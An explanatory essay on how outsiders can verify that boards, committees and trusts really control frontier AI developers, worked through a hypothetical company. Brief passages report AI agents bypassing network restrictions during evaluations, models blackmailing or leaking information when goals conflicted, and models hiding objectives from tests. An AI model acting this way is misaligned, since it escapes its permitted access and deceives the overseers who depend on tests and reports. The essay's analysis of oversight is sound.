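# Verifying institutional control over AI development and deployment

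## What it means for an institution to control an AI developer

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and are usually known as frontier developers. Criminals can misuse these models for cyberattacks, and the models can act in ways their makers did not intend. The companies and the governments that monitor them therefore tell the public that some body, such as a board of directors, a trust, a charitable foundation or a regulator, has the authority to direct, delay or stop the work. Institutional control is the standing power of such a body to do these things. Verifying it means finding out from evidence whether the body has that power and whether the power would work.

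Institutional control differs from technical control, which is the ability to monitor, restrain or switch off an AI system. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the governance of frontier AI, describes institutional control as whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that the company should use its technical controls, and must answer for it if they fail to act. A company could have either kind of control without the other. For example, it could have an excellent off switch but nobody entitled to order its use, or a committee with full legal power over a system that its engineers cannot contain.

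### One company and its chain of authority

Calder AI, a hypothetical company, trains large models and sells access to them. It claims on its website that "our safety committee can stop any release." The committee gets its power from outside itself, so anyone testing the claim has to trace that authority from the law down to the engineers.

Calder, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh the public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its public share offering, also lists the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct among those it must balance. Company law of this kind determines which bodies a company must have and what its directors must consider, but it lets the directors decide whether to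 sell a particular model, unless another statute forbids the sale.

Shareholders elect and remove directors and vote on changes to the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, but they do not approve models. Calder's four founders hold 60 per cent of the votes, so they can choose the directors by themselves. Some companies divide these rights among different classes of share. Anthropic has given an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect most of its directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. Owners and trustees mostly influence a company by changing who sits on its board, which takes time.

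Calder's board has seven directors. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget and adopts the safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do if they reach set thresholds. The board can order the company to stop any activity. But the directors meet only six times a year, and most of what they know comes from the managers they supervise.

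Boards delegate for this reason. Calder's board has given the job of approving releases to a safety committee of three directors. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers' frameworks and found board-level risk oversight at only three of them. Anthropic was one of the three, but the review rated its oversight low because the company had no designated risk committee. By October 2026 Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee with two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

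The engineers who train and deploy the models are at the end of the chain. They choose the data, run the tests, start the computing jobs and hold the passwords. The committee's decisions take effect only when an engineer acts on them, and the committee learns of a problem only if someone reports it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run or which incidents to class as minor, may have determined the outcome before any committee meets.

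### Four questions in one sentence

Each step in the chain is an authority relation, which specifies who may decide what, over whom, under which document, and subject to whose override. The document, called the instrument, may be a statute, a certificate of incorporation, bylaws, a trust agreement, a contract or, as with Calder's committee, a charter that the board adopted. An override is any lawful or practical way for someone else to cancel, amend or get around the authority. With these terms, the sentence on Calder's website can be split into four questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

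1. Does the power exist on paper?
2. Can someone override it?
3. Does the committee use it?
4. Does its use reach the actual models and computers?

Calder's committee has less formal power than the website suggests. Under its charter, the committee "may withhold approval of the public release of a new model." This does not cover updates to existing models or any use of a model by Calder's own staff.

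The committee's power also has limits that do not appear in the charter. Calder's bylaws allow a majority of the board to rewrite the charter or dissolve the committee, and the founders, with their 60 per cent, can replace the board. Besides these legal overrides, the committee can face practical pressure. Calder has promised a large customer its next model by a fixed date, with heavy penalties for delay, and a committee that knows this may hesitate to use its power. Pressure can also reverse a decision after it is made, as when employees and investors brought Sam Altman back as OpenAI's chief executive four days after the board dismissed him in November 2023.

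It is harder to tell whether the committee uses its power. In two years it has met nine times, approved eleven releases and refused none. Perhaps all eleven models were safe, or perhaps the members approve whatever the managers bring. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop power that nobody has ever used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", but they also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops might mean that the committee is vigilant or that earlier work was careless. They would rather know how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. As an example of an unused power, they cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad authority over Credit Suisse and used many of its powers over the years, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

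The last question is how closely the committee's decisions control what happens on the computers. Calder rents its computers in two data centres, where six engineers can start or stop a training job, and its staff work with each new model for months before the committee sees it. Much can go wrong in those months. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations panel's report, describe how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Because this happened during training and testing, a committee whose authority begins at public release would have had no chance to stop it.

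### Having control and being able to confirm it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The source of the evidence matters a great deal for claims about control, and verification in the stricter sense means checking a claim against evidence that the person making it does not fully control. For example, Calder can edit its own website at any time, but it cannot as easily change Delaware's copy of its certificate of incorporation or what a former committee member tells an interviewer.

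Verification produces assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence and stated to a given level. Financial auditors distinguish limited assurance from the stronger reasonable assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how far the auditor has to rely on what the company provides. Trust means relying on someone's word or character without checking the particular claim. (A trust in the legal sense, such as the one that elects Anthropic's directors, is a different thing.) A customer who has known the chair of Calder's committee for twenty years may have good grounds for trust, but cannot pass those grounds on to anyone else.

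Calder's committee may have control that no outsider can confirm. Suppose that in March its members informally objected to a model, and the engineers spent two months retraining it before the committee voted to approve it. The objection appears only in the minutes, which Calder keeps private. The committee changed the model, but outsiders saw only that the product was late and that the committee, as always, had not refused approval.

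An institution can also appear to have control when it has none. Calder might publish the charter and the dates of all nine meetings, and an accountant might confirm that each meeting took place, while the papers for each one reached the members the day after the release. Every published fact would be true, but the committee would control nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations for when an organisation adopts a structure that makes it look legitimate but continues its daily practice as before. Anyone who checks only whether the structure exists will miss it.

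### Who needs the answers, and what they can see

Many people have a stake in whether Calder's sentence is true, and they look at the company from very different positions.

| Who | Why the answer matters to them | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | They must judge whether to rely on the company's own checks or step in | Whatever a statute or a settlement entitles them to demand |
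| Investors | A stop can delay revenue, and a missing stop can end in a disaster that costs far more | Securities filings, with share classes, voting rights and the names of directors |
| Customers | They build their own products on the model and answer to their own users | Published safety frameworks, test reports and the terms of their contract |
| Employees | They want to know whether raising a concern can change a decision | Their own team's work and internal messages, but seldom the board's papers |
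| The public | They bear the risk without having agreed to it | Company statements, news reports and public filings |

None of these groups normally sees the records that would show whether the committee uses its power. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes, approval emails, escalation threads and decision logs among the material an auditor might need, along with interviews of the staff who run each process. Companies give some outside testers private access, but mostly under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the quality of a company's governance is hard to judge because the law requires companies to publish so little.

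Investors in a listed company have the fullest documents of any outsider, but regulators do not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has passed judgement on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. Checks inside the companies may not be much better. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reported little evidence that existing assurance work extends beyond particular technical claims to company-wide governance, which is what a claim like Calder's concerns.

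### Why the question is live in late 2026

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month as part of a voluntary White House accord, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It is also unclear how much they will examine beyond the models, and an auditor who tests only a model may never ask who could have stopped its development or deployment.

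Five of the six now answer to public shareholders. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia have for years. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported. OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork by then but does not plan to list until 2027. A listing makes share classes and committee memberships public. It also brings in owners who lose money when a committee delays a product. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit.

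The developers also use AI to build AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who read Anthropic's filing closely, concluded that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up work on their own successors (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This can leave an institution too little time to exercise control. Engineers at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Calder's committee takes six weeks to review a model, which is quick enough for a company that trains one new model a year. But if the model under review is already helping to train the next one, much of what the committee might want to prevent will have happened before it votes.

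## Does control that outsiders cannot check give more than trust?

Calder would say "our safety committee can stop any release" on its website whether or not it were true. If the committee has real power, Calder wants customers and regulators to know, and if it has none, Calder still wants them to believe it does. Calder loses nothing by publishing the sentence in either case, and economists call this kind of statement cheap talk. A careful reader should become more confident in the control only after seeing evidence that is more likely to appear if the control is real than if it is not, and a sentence that any company would publish is not such evidence. If this is right, control that outsiders cannot check gives them nothing beyond the trust they already had.

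### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes the argument exact. Suppose that in 60 of 100 companies like Calder, the safety committee could really stop a release. An outsider who knows only this should give any one of them a 60 per cent chance of having real control. If all 100 then publish the same sentence, the probability is still 60 per cent, because the sentence does not distinguish the 60 from the other 40.

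Suppose instead that an examiner reads each committee's papers and interviews staff. The examiner passes 95 per cent of the companies with real control, but also 30 per cent of the others, perhaps because they keep good paperwork. So 57 companies with real control pass, along with 12 that lack it, and an outsider can be 83 per cent confident that a company that passed has real control (57 out of 69). If a tougher examiner passes only 10 per cent of the companies without control, the figure rises to 93 per cent (57 out of 61).

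In general, evidence multiplies the odds that a control is real by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the control is real divided by the chance of seeing it if the control is not. A prior of 60 per cent means odds of 1.5.

| What the outsider learns | Chance if control is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of real control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
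| The company makes the claim | 100% | 100% | 1 | 60% |
| It passes the ordinary examination | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 83% |
| It passes the tougher examination | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 93% |
| It fails the tougher examination | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 8% |

Most of the value comes from catching companies without control. Even if the ordinary examiner passed every genuine company, the result would still be about 83 per cent. A check also brings together people who began far apart. A sceptic who starts at 20 per cent and an admirer who starts at 90 per cent keep those figures after reading the bare claim on Calder's website, but a pass in the tougher examination takes them to 70 and 99 per cent. Their starting figures come from trust, which is based on reputation, past conduct and personal acquaintance.

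Brundage, Avin and colleagues brought the demand for verifiable claims into AI policy with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). Brundage also led the 2026 proposal for AI Assurance Levels. By 2020 many AI companies had adopted ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could hardly check whether the companies followed them. The 2020 report defined verifiable claims as statements that are precise enough to be falsifiable and whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. Its examples of what developers typically promise range from following a stated protocol for using data to acting broadly in society's interests. An auditor with access to the logs could refute the first, but it is hard to imagine what would refute the second. Calder's sentence is falsifiable, because a single release over the committee's objection would disprove it.

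The report gives three reasons for wanting verifiable claims. People whom AI may harm deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Outsiders can also raise the standard they expect once claims are verifiable. And developers who cannot see whether their rivals are cutting corners have more reason to cut corners themselves. The report compares AI with air travel, where passengers rely on a system of laws, technologies and institutions and largely ignore manufacturers' publicity about safety. It also adapts the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust, in which trusting someone means judging them likely enough to act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, for cooperation to make sense. By that definition, a customer who needs 80 per cent confidence in Calder before building a product on its model should decline at 60 per cent and accept at 83. The report does not treat verification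 as enough, since some important claims cannot be verified, and governments and standards bodies also have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Making a vague promise falsifiable takes work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) did this for AI companies' pledges to the US government by setting a criterion for each one. For example, a company meets the pledge to share information about risks through a forum only if the forum restricts who may join and what members do with the information.

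### Penalties, costly promises and insiders

Most company statements carry some risk of punishment if they are false. US securities law lets investors sue a company that misled them on a point material to their decision, and consumer law forbids deceptive claims about products. A company with a powerless committee therefore has to weigh the gain from a false claim against the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If the claim brings in $50 million of business and the penalty is $500 million, a purely calculating company will keep quiet once it puts the chance of exposure above 10 per cent. Suppose that this deters half of the 40 companies without real control. Then 80 companies make the claim, 60 of them truthfully, and a reader can be 75 per cent confident that Calder's claim is true, although nobody has examined Calder.

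This is a real gain, but it depends on the chance of exposure. If nobody could ever find out, the expected penalty would be zero and all 40 companies would make the claim. A court or regulator that can demand minutes and question directors does check the claim, but later than a customer would like and perhaps after the harm. Warranties have the same weakness. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics of disclosure, point out that sellers give warranties on cars and televisions but almost never on hospital care, partly because patients find it hard to judge the quality of treatment even afterwards. Governance is more like hospital care, because a customer who has seen two years without a disaster cannot tell whether the committee prevented one or Calder was lucky.

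Punishing a company later also requires a fixed statement to compare with its conduct, and companies revise their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. On a strict standard, the accounts failed to identify 64 per cent of the material changes, though the figure falls to 30 per cent if naming the general area of a change is enough. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and on the strict standard the accounts missed 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. In nine cases a company changed the text of a file but kept the same address or version label.

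These percentages are approximate, because a language model did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. But weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions where Zhu could make the comparison. Companies could easily fix this by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision, as Anthropic does for its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that one such copy showed all five material changes, and that a reader of the company's other notes would have missed two of them on the strict standard. The European Union and California both regulate revisions, but neither requires a company to list every change to its commitments.

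A company can also provide very good evidence of control by making a promise that is hard to break. Calder's founders hold 60 per cent of the votes, so they can easily withdraw any promise that needs only a simple majority to undo. Calder could instead write the committee's powers into its certificate of incorporation and require an 80 per cent vote to remove them. This would deter founders who meant to ignore the committee more than founders who meant to respect it. Suppose that half of the companies with real control would accept the restriction, and 5 per cent of those without it. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the probability that a company has real control rises to 94 per cent if it accepts, slightly more than if it had passed the tougher examination. Political scientists study the same problem between states, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* traces outcomes as bad as war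 to situations in which nobody can send a credible signal.

However, the outsider must now confirm that the clause exists, that it is as hard to remove as Calder suggests, and that no other agreement cancels it. Delaware's copy of the certificate shows whether the clause exists and helps establish how hard it is to remove, but a private side agreement would appear in no public register. The dispute over Anthropic's unpublished Trust Agreement arose from a similar gap. Safety frameworks are a much weaker form of commitment. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, developers revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, no outside body can impose consequences for poor performance, and a developer that lowers its standards gives its rivals a commercial reason to follow. Costly signals can also conflict with privacy and security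 and confuse some of the people they are meant for, according to *Decoding Intentions*, a study by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

Any of Calder's employees could reveal that the committee is a sham, so their silence is also some evidence that its control is real. If insiders have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a sham within two years, they will expose 8 of the 40 companies without control. The other 92 companies include the 60 with real control, so two years of silence raise the probability of real control from 60 to 65 per cent. If the chance of exposure is 70 per cent, the same silence raises it to 83 per cent, as much as the ordinary examination does.

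Whether the chance is nearer 20 or 70 per cent depends on what employees can see and what happens to them if they speak. People can also witness something important without understanding it, as OpenAI's engineers did with the agents' traffic in May 2026. An insider's report may also be false. A dismissed employee may have a grievance, for example, so someone has to compare the accusation with the minutes. Relying on insiders therefore gives outsiders evidence largely because it involves more people in checking.

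### Control that works without anyone knowing

A control can reduce risk even if nobody outside can confirm that it exists. When Calder's committee objected informally in March and the engineers retrained the model for two months, the model became safer whether or not the public heard about it. Suppose an effective committee reduces a release's chance of causing serious harm from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. If Calder's committee is effective, the risk is 1 per cent, whatever outsiders believe.

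But an outsider has to act on what they know. At 60 per cent confidence, an insurer should treat the risk as 2.2 per cent, and as about 1.2 per cent after Calder passes the tougher examination. The examination did not change the model, but it changed the premium the insurer can justify and might change whether a regulator needs to step in. The unverified control protects the public but does not assure them, and they cannot distinguish Calder from a company that offers no protection at all.

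Calder also loses something by restraining itself in private, because a rival that cannot see the two-month delay has no reason to match it and may release its own model in the meantime. This is the third reason in the 2020 report, and it means that a control that works well inside one company can fail to slow an industry. Calder may also be mistaken about its own control. Its directors might believe that their committee covers every release when the charter leaves out updates to existing models, a gap that an outside reader could find in an afternoon.

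### What an outsider can conclude from silence

Outsiders can also learn from what a company chooses not to publish. Suppose a fair examiner would score five companies' controls at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, but customers cannot tell the companies apart and assume each has the average score, 60. The best company gains by publishing its score. The average of the rest then falls to 50, so the company that scores 80 publishes too. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the company that scores 60 publishes. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer that a company that publishes nothing has the worst controls.

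Economists call this process unravelling. Dranove and Jin credit the result to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom and list its assumptions, including that publishing is free, that quality varies along one well-defined dimension, that sellers know their own quality, and that customers expect the worst of a seller who says nothing. Many markets do not meet these assumptions. Restaurants seldom published their hygiene reports until the law required it. Cigarette makers had a different reason for silence, since advertising even a less harmful cigarette would have drawn attention to the harm that all cigarettes do. AI companies might be in a similar position if publishing details of how they govern dangerous models made customers nervous about the whole industry.

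Readers are often less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which some players held private information and could choose whether to reveal it. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. The other players were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. Customers of an AI company get almost no such feedback, because they rarely learn what a committee's minutes contained.

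The greater difficulty for Calder's case is that an honest company may have good reasons for secrecy. Committee minutes can describe unfixed security weaknesses, ways around a model's safeguards, legal advice, or complaints about named employees. Suppose first that such reasons hardly matter, and that 70 per cent of companies with real control publish their records while 20 per cent of the others do. A company that does not publish then has only a 36 per cent chance of having real control. Now suppose that, because of legitimate secrecy, just 20 per cent of companies with real control publish, against 10 per cent of the others. The chance for a company that does not publish is then 57 per cent, close to the outsider's starting estimate.

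The outsider should therefore consider each document separately. The committee's charter contains none of these secrets, so withholding it invites suspicion. The company can let an independent person read the minutes in confidence and publish a conclusion. This is again a form of checking, and it raises the question of how well auditors perform when the company pays them.

Compulsory publication would not solve every problem. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a seller who must disclose everything it learns chooses to learn less. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects. If Calder had to publish all its minutes, the committee might settle difficult matters by telephone, without minutes.

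### The case against too much checking

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that more checking can leave people with less reason for trust. Her first point is that guarantees are always incomplete. Auditors examine the accounts, but somebody has to trust the auditors, and she sees no complete solution to this problem. Her second is that inspection can distort the behavior of the people inspected. British schools had reason to choose easier examinations because league tables counted grades, and hospitals shortened waiting lists by concentrating on the procedures that were quickest to clear. Third, she doubts that openness prevents deception. People who know that their words will become public may write blandly or massage the truth, and large amounts of information don't help readers who cannot tell where it came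 from.

A check does not have to be perfect to be useful, so the objection about guardians is weaker than it looks. The ordinary examiner in the example above passes 30 per cent of companies that lack control, yet a pass still raises confidence that a company has control from 60 to 83 per cent. A pass from a second examiner with the same record, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would raise it to 94 per cent. The danger in AI auditing is that the mistakes will not be independent, since two examiners who rely on the same documents from the company will tend to make the same ones.

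Her point about distorted work is stronger, but it applies to some groups more than others. A committee that meets nine times in two years can easily keep careful records. Engineers would have to document hundreds of smaller decisions, which could be a heavy burden, and they might start choosing tests that look good in a report.

O'Neill still wanted some kinds of scrutiny. She wanted people to be able to trace a particular statement to its source and question that source. She also called for "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge the evidence. An experienced examiner who could question the members of Calder's committee might satisfy her, but a web page listing Calder's meetings would not. In an interview for the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, she added that trustworthiness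 matters more than trust. If Calder's committee is powerless, a campaign that persuades the public to trust it makes matters worse.

She also warned against inferring trust from behaviour when people have no alternative. Someone who drinks tap water when they could buy bottled water presumably trusts the supplier, but nobody can opt out of a public harm. By the same reasoning, living alongside AI companies, or even using their products, is poor evidence that people trust how those companies govern themselves.

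Michael Power's *The Audit Society* gives a sociologist's version of this worry, drawn from the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Power argues that as demands for accountability grow, organisations reshape themselves to be auditable, and audits come to examine their systems of control more than the work itself. Calder could respond to an audit by holding more meetings, numbering its minutes and having every member sign an attendance sheet. These things are easy to inspect, but a company with a powerless committee can do them just as well. Eventually 80 per cent of companies with powerless committees might pass the examination, instead of 30 per cent. A pass would then raise an outsider's confidence only from 60 to 64 per cent, despite the extra work.

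Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, rejected Power's label but acknowledged how widely his terms had spread. Power (2019) has since qualified the idea in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, which proposed an account of how audit trails sustain and expand themselves and concluded that auditing does not necessarily undermine the value of what it examines and may even add to it. Power's argument is best read as a warning about which checks to choose. An examiner who compares the date on the committee's papers with the date of the release is harder to satisfy with paperwork than one who counts signatures.

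### Evidence that cannot support the claim

Research on testing AI models has a similar problem. In the position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence given for it cannot support what it asserts. A fragile claim may still be true, but people tend to treat it as better supported than it is.

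Seth and Sankarapu's main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. Developers mostly test models by giving them tasks and observing the output. A model that hides an objective during the test can produce the same output as a model without one, so the output is very weak evidence for the claim (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), and more tests of the same kind do not help. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models distinguished tests from real use. They accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower questions, such as whether a model has a given capability or shows a measurable bias.

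Better evidence may come from inside the model. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to catch 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In another, teams with interpretability tools did materially better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data. Both results required access that independent verifiers do not normally have. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments from around the world and found none whose claims could all be verified with the access verifiers usually have. That comparison is less firm than the argument about hidden objectives, because they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text and their ratings involve judgements about what a verifier ought to be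 able to obtain.

One objection to their argument is that aviation and medicine manage with tests and documented safety cases. They answer that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than how AI systems fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the possible failures. They consider the strongest objection to be that a probe might give the same result every time without detecting what matters, which would only replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. They propose requiring three different kinds of internal evidence to agree and, if that fails, asking developers to make narrower claims.

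The two conditions apply to committees as well as models. Outsiders cannot check Calder's sentence at all, so it meets the first. An accountant's confirmation that all nine meetings took place does not meet the first, because another accountant could repeat the work, but it meets the second, because a powerless committee can hold nine meetings too. The record of eleven approvals and no refusals has the same defect. Calder could follow Seth and Sankarapu's last suggestion and claim less than it does on its website. It could say, "The committee received the test results at least five days before each of the eleven votes," which an examiner with access to the company's email could check.

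## Finding the documents that give someone authority, and what can override them

Calder's safety committee needs legal power over releases for its votes to be binding, even if it received the test results five days before each vote. An examiner therefore has to trace the committee's authority from the claim on the website through the documents behind it, and then look for anything that could override it.

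### Restating the claim

The claim "Our safety committee can stop any release" is too vague to trace. The examiner should first rewrite it to specify a holder, a power, an object and conditions, using the most specific document available, which at Calder is the committee's charter. The holder is a committee of three directors. Its power is to withhold approval, which is weaker than a power to order people to stop because it affects only activities that need approval. The object is the public release of a new model. The condition is a majority of the three members, but the charter has no rule for what happens if they do not vote.

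That gap could determine the outcome of a dispute, because Calder's managers might treat silence as consent while the committee treats it as refusal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company safety policy, settles the question in advance. It lets the chief executive or a designated person decide even if the internal Safety Advisory Group does not participate, so the group cannot block a release by delaying its advice.

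Restating a claim also shows whether it concerns a power or a duty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

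The change ended Anthropic's duty to pause, but it did not take away anyone's power to pause. According to the version history kept by Anthropic (2026), the company clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

### Finding the instrument

The examiner then looks for the document that creates the power. The table lists the kinds of document a Delaware company such as Calder may have, roughly in order of legal force. If two documents conflict, the one higher in the table usually prevails.

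| Instrument | What it proves | Who can change it | Where an outsider can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | That the board manages the company, and how it may delegate | The legislature | Free online |
| Certificate of incorporation | Limits on the board, and which matters need a shareholder vote | The board and a majority of votes, or more if the certificate requires it | Delaware's company registry, for a fee; securities filings |
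| Share-class terms | Who elects which directors | As above, usually with a separate vote of the affected class | Same places as the certificate |
| Bylaws | How the board meets, votes and forms committees | Shareholders, and the board if the certificate allows | Securities filings; often private at unlisted companies |
| Shareholder and voting agreements | Promises about votes, board seats or vetoes | The parties | Securities filings if they are important enough; otherwise private |
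| Trust agreement | What trustees may do, and who chooses them | Whoever the agreement specifies | Often private |
| Agreement with a regulator | What the company has promised a public authority | The company and the regulator together | The regulator's website or a records request |
| Committee charter | What the board has handed to a committee | The board | Company website, or private |
| Delegation of authority | Which officers may approve what | The board or chief executive | Seldom public |
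| Safety framework | The company's stated process for handling risk | Management, sometimes with board approval | Company website; archives |
| Blog post | Only that the company made the claim | The company, at any time | Company website; archives |

The terms of a share class are usually part of the certificate of incorporation and have the same legal force. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through Class T shares, and the OpenAI Foundation controls board seats through Class N shares.

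The ranking is less clear for the contracts in the middle of the table. A contract binds only the people who sign it, but it can take decisions away from a board. In 2024 a Delaware judge held that a company could not give its founder a contractual veto over much of the board's work. Within months the state legislature changed the law to allow such contracts, provided that they do not contradict the certificate. An examiner who reads Calder's certificate and bylaws but none of its investor agreements could miss a veto that can override the whole board.

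The documents near the top of the table rarely mention AI models, and those that do are mostly easy to change. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic to defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's process for such decisions is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, near the bottom of the table. One exception is OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, which lets a safety committee halt a release and which OpenAI cannot rewrite alone.

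It is therefore easiest to start near the bottom, with the document that mentions models, and ask who adopted it and what gave them the authority. Calder's board adopted the committee's charter. The bylaws let the board form committees, the certificate does not reserve release decisions for shareholders, and Delaware law lets a board delegate most decisions to a committee of its own directors, so the chain of authority is complete. If Calder had filled the committee with engineers and lawyers who were not directors, it would not have been a board committee in law. Its authority would have come from whichever executive set it up, who could withdraw it at any time.

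The examiner also needs the text that applied on the day of a particular decision, which may no longer be on the company's website. Archives such as AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, help with this. Its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* marks that version as defunct.

### Listing the overrides

Once the chain is complete, the examiner lists the ways someone could break it. Moving the powers of Calder's committee from its charter into the certificate would make them harder to remove, but how much harder depends on the vote needed to amend the certificate. If removing them took two-thirds of all votes, the founders, who hold 60 per cent, would need only a sixth of the other shareholders' votes. If it took 80 per cent, they would need half.

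A two-thirds threshold is easier to meet if it counts only votes cast rather than all votes. Suppose the founders hold 60 of 100 votes, and the holders of half the other votes do not vote. The founders then have 60 of the 80 votes cast, or 75 per cent, and can meet the threshold without anyone's help. Delaware law prevents a smaller majority from repealing a supermajority clause in a certificate. But a merger can leave a company with a different certificate, so the clause should cover mergers too.

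Safety frameworks change more often than certificates. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, Google published four editions of its framework in 23 months, and Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. Changes can also strengthen controls. Anthropic's April revision let its trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* rated governance audits as the slowest kind to go out of date, because governance structures and escalation authorities seldom change. That is plausible for a certificate, but an audit of Anthropic's decision rights in March would have been out of date a month later, when the trust gained its new powers.

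An organization can also revise a limit just when it starts to restrict the organization's work. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the company determined that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused some training and kept its largest planned run of one type on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the framework. The pause is good evidence that someone at OpenAI can stop work, but weaker evidence that the framework caused them to, because managers might have made the same choice without one.

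People can also weaken a committee by choosing its members, without changing any document. OpenAI's chief executive or a designated person appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid giving unwelcome advice. Overlapping membership can have a similar effect. If two of the three members of Calder's committee were also executives, they would be reviewing their own proposals. Many directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it oversees.

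Control over money and information is harder to see in a charter. A committee that cannot hire its own expert has to rely on the managers to judge their own tests. The examiner should find out who pays for the committee's advice, who sets its agenda and who can see the test results before the members do.

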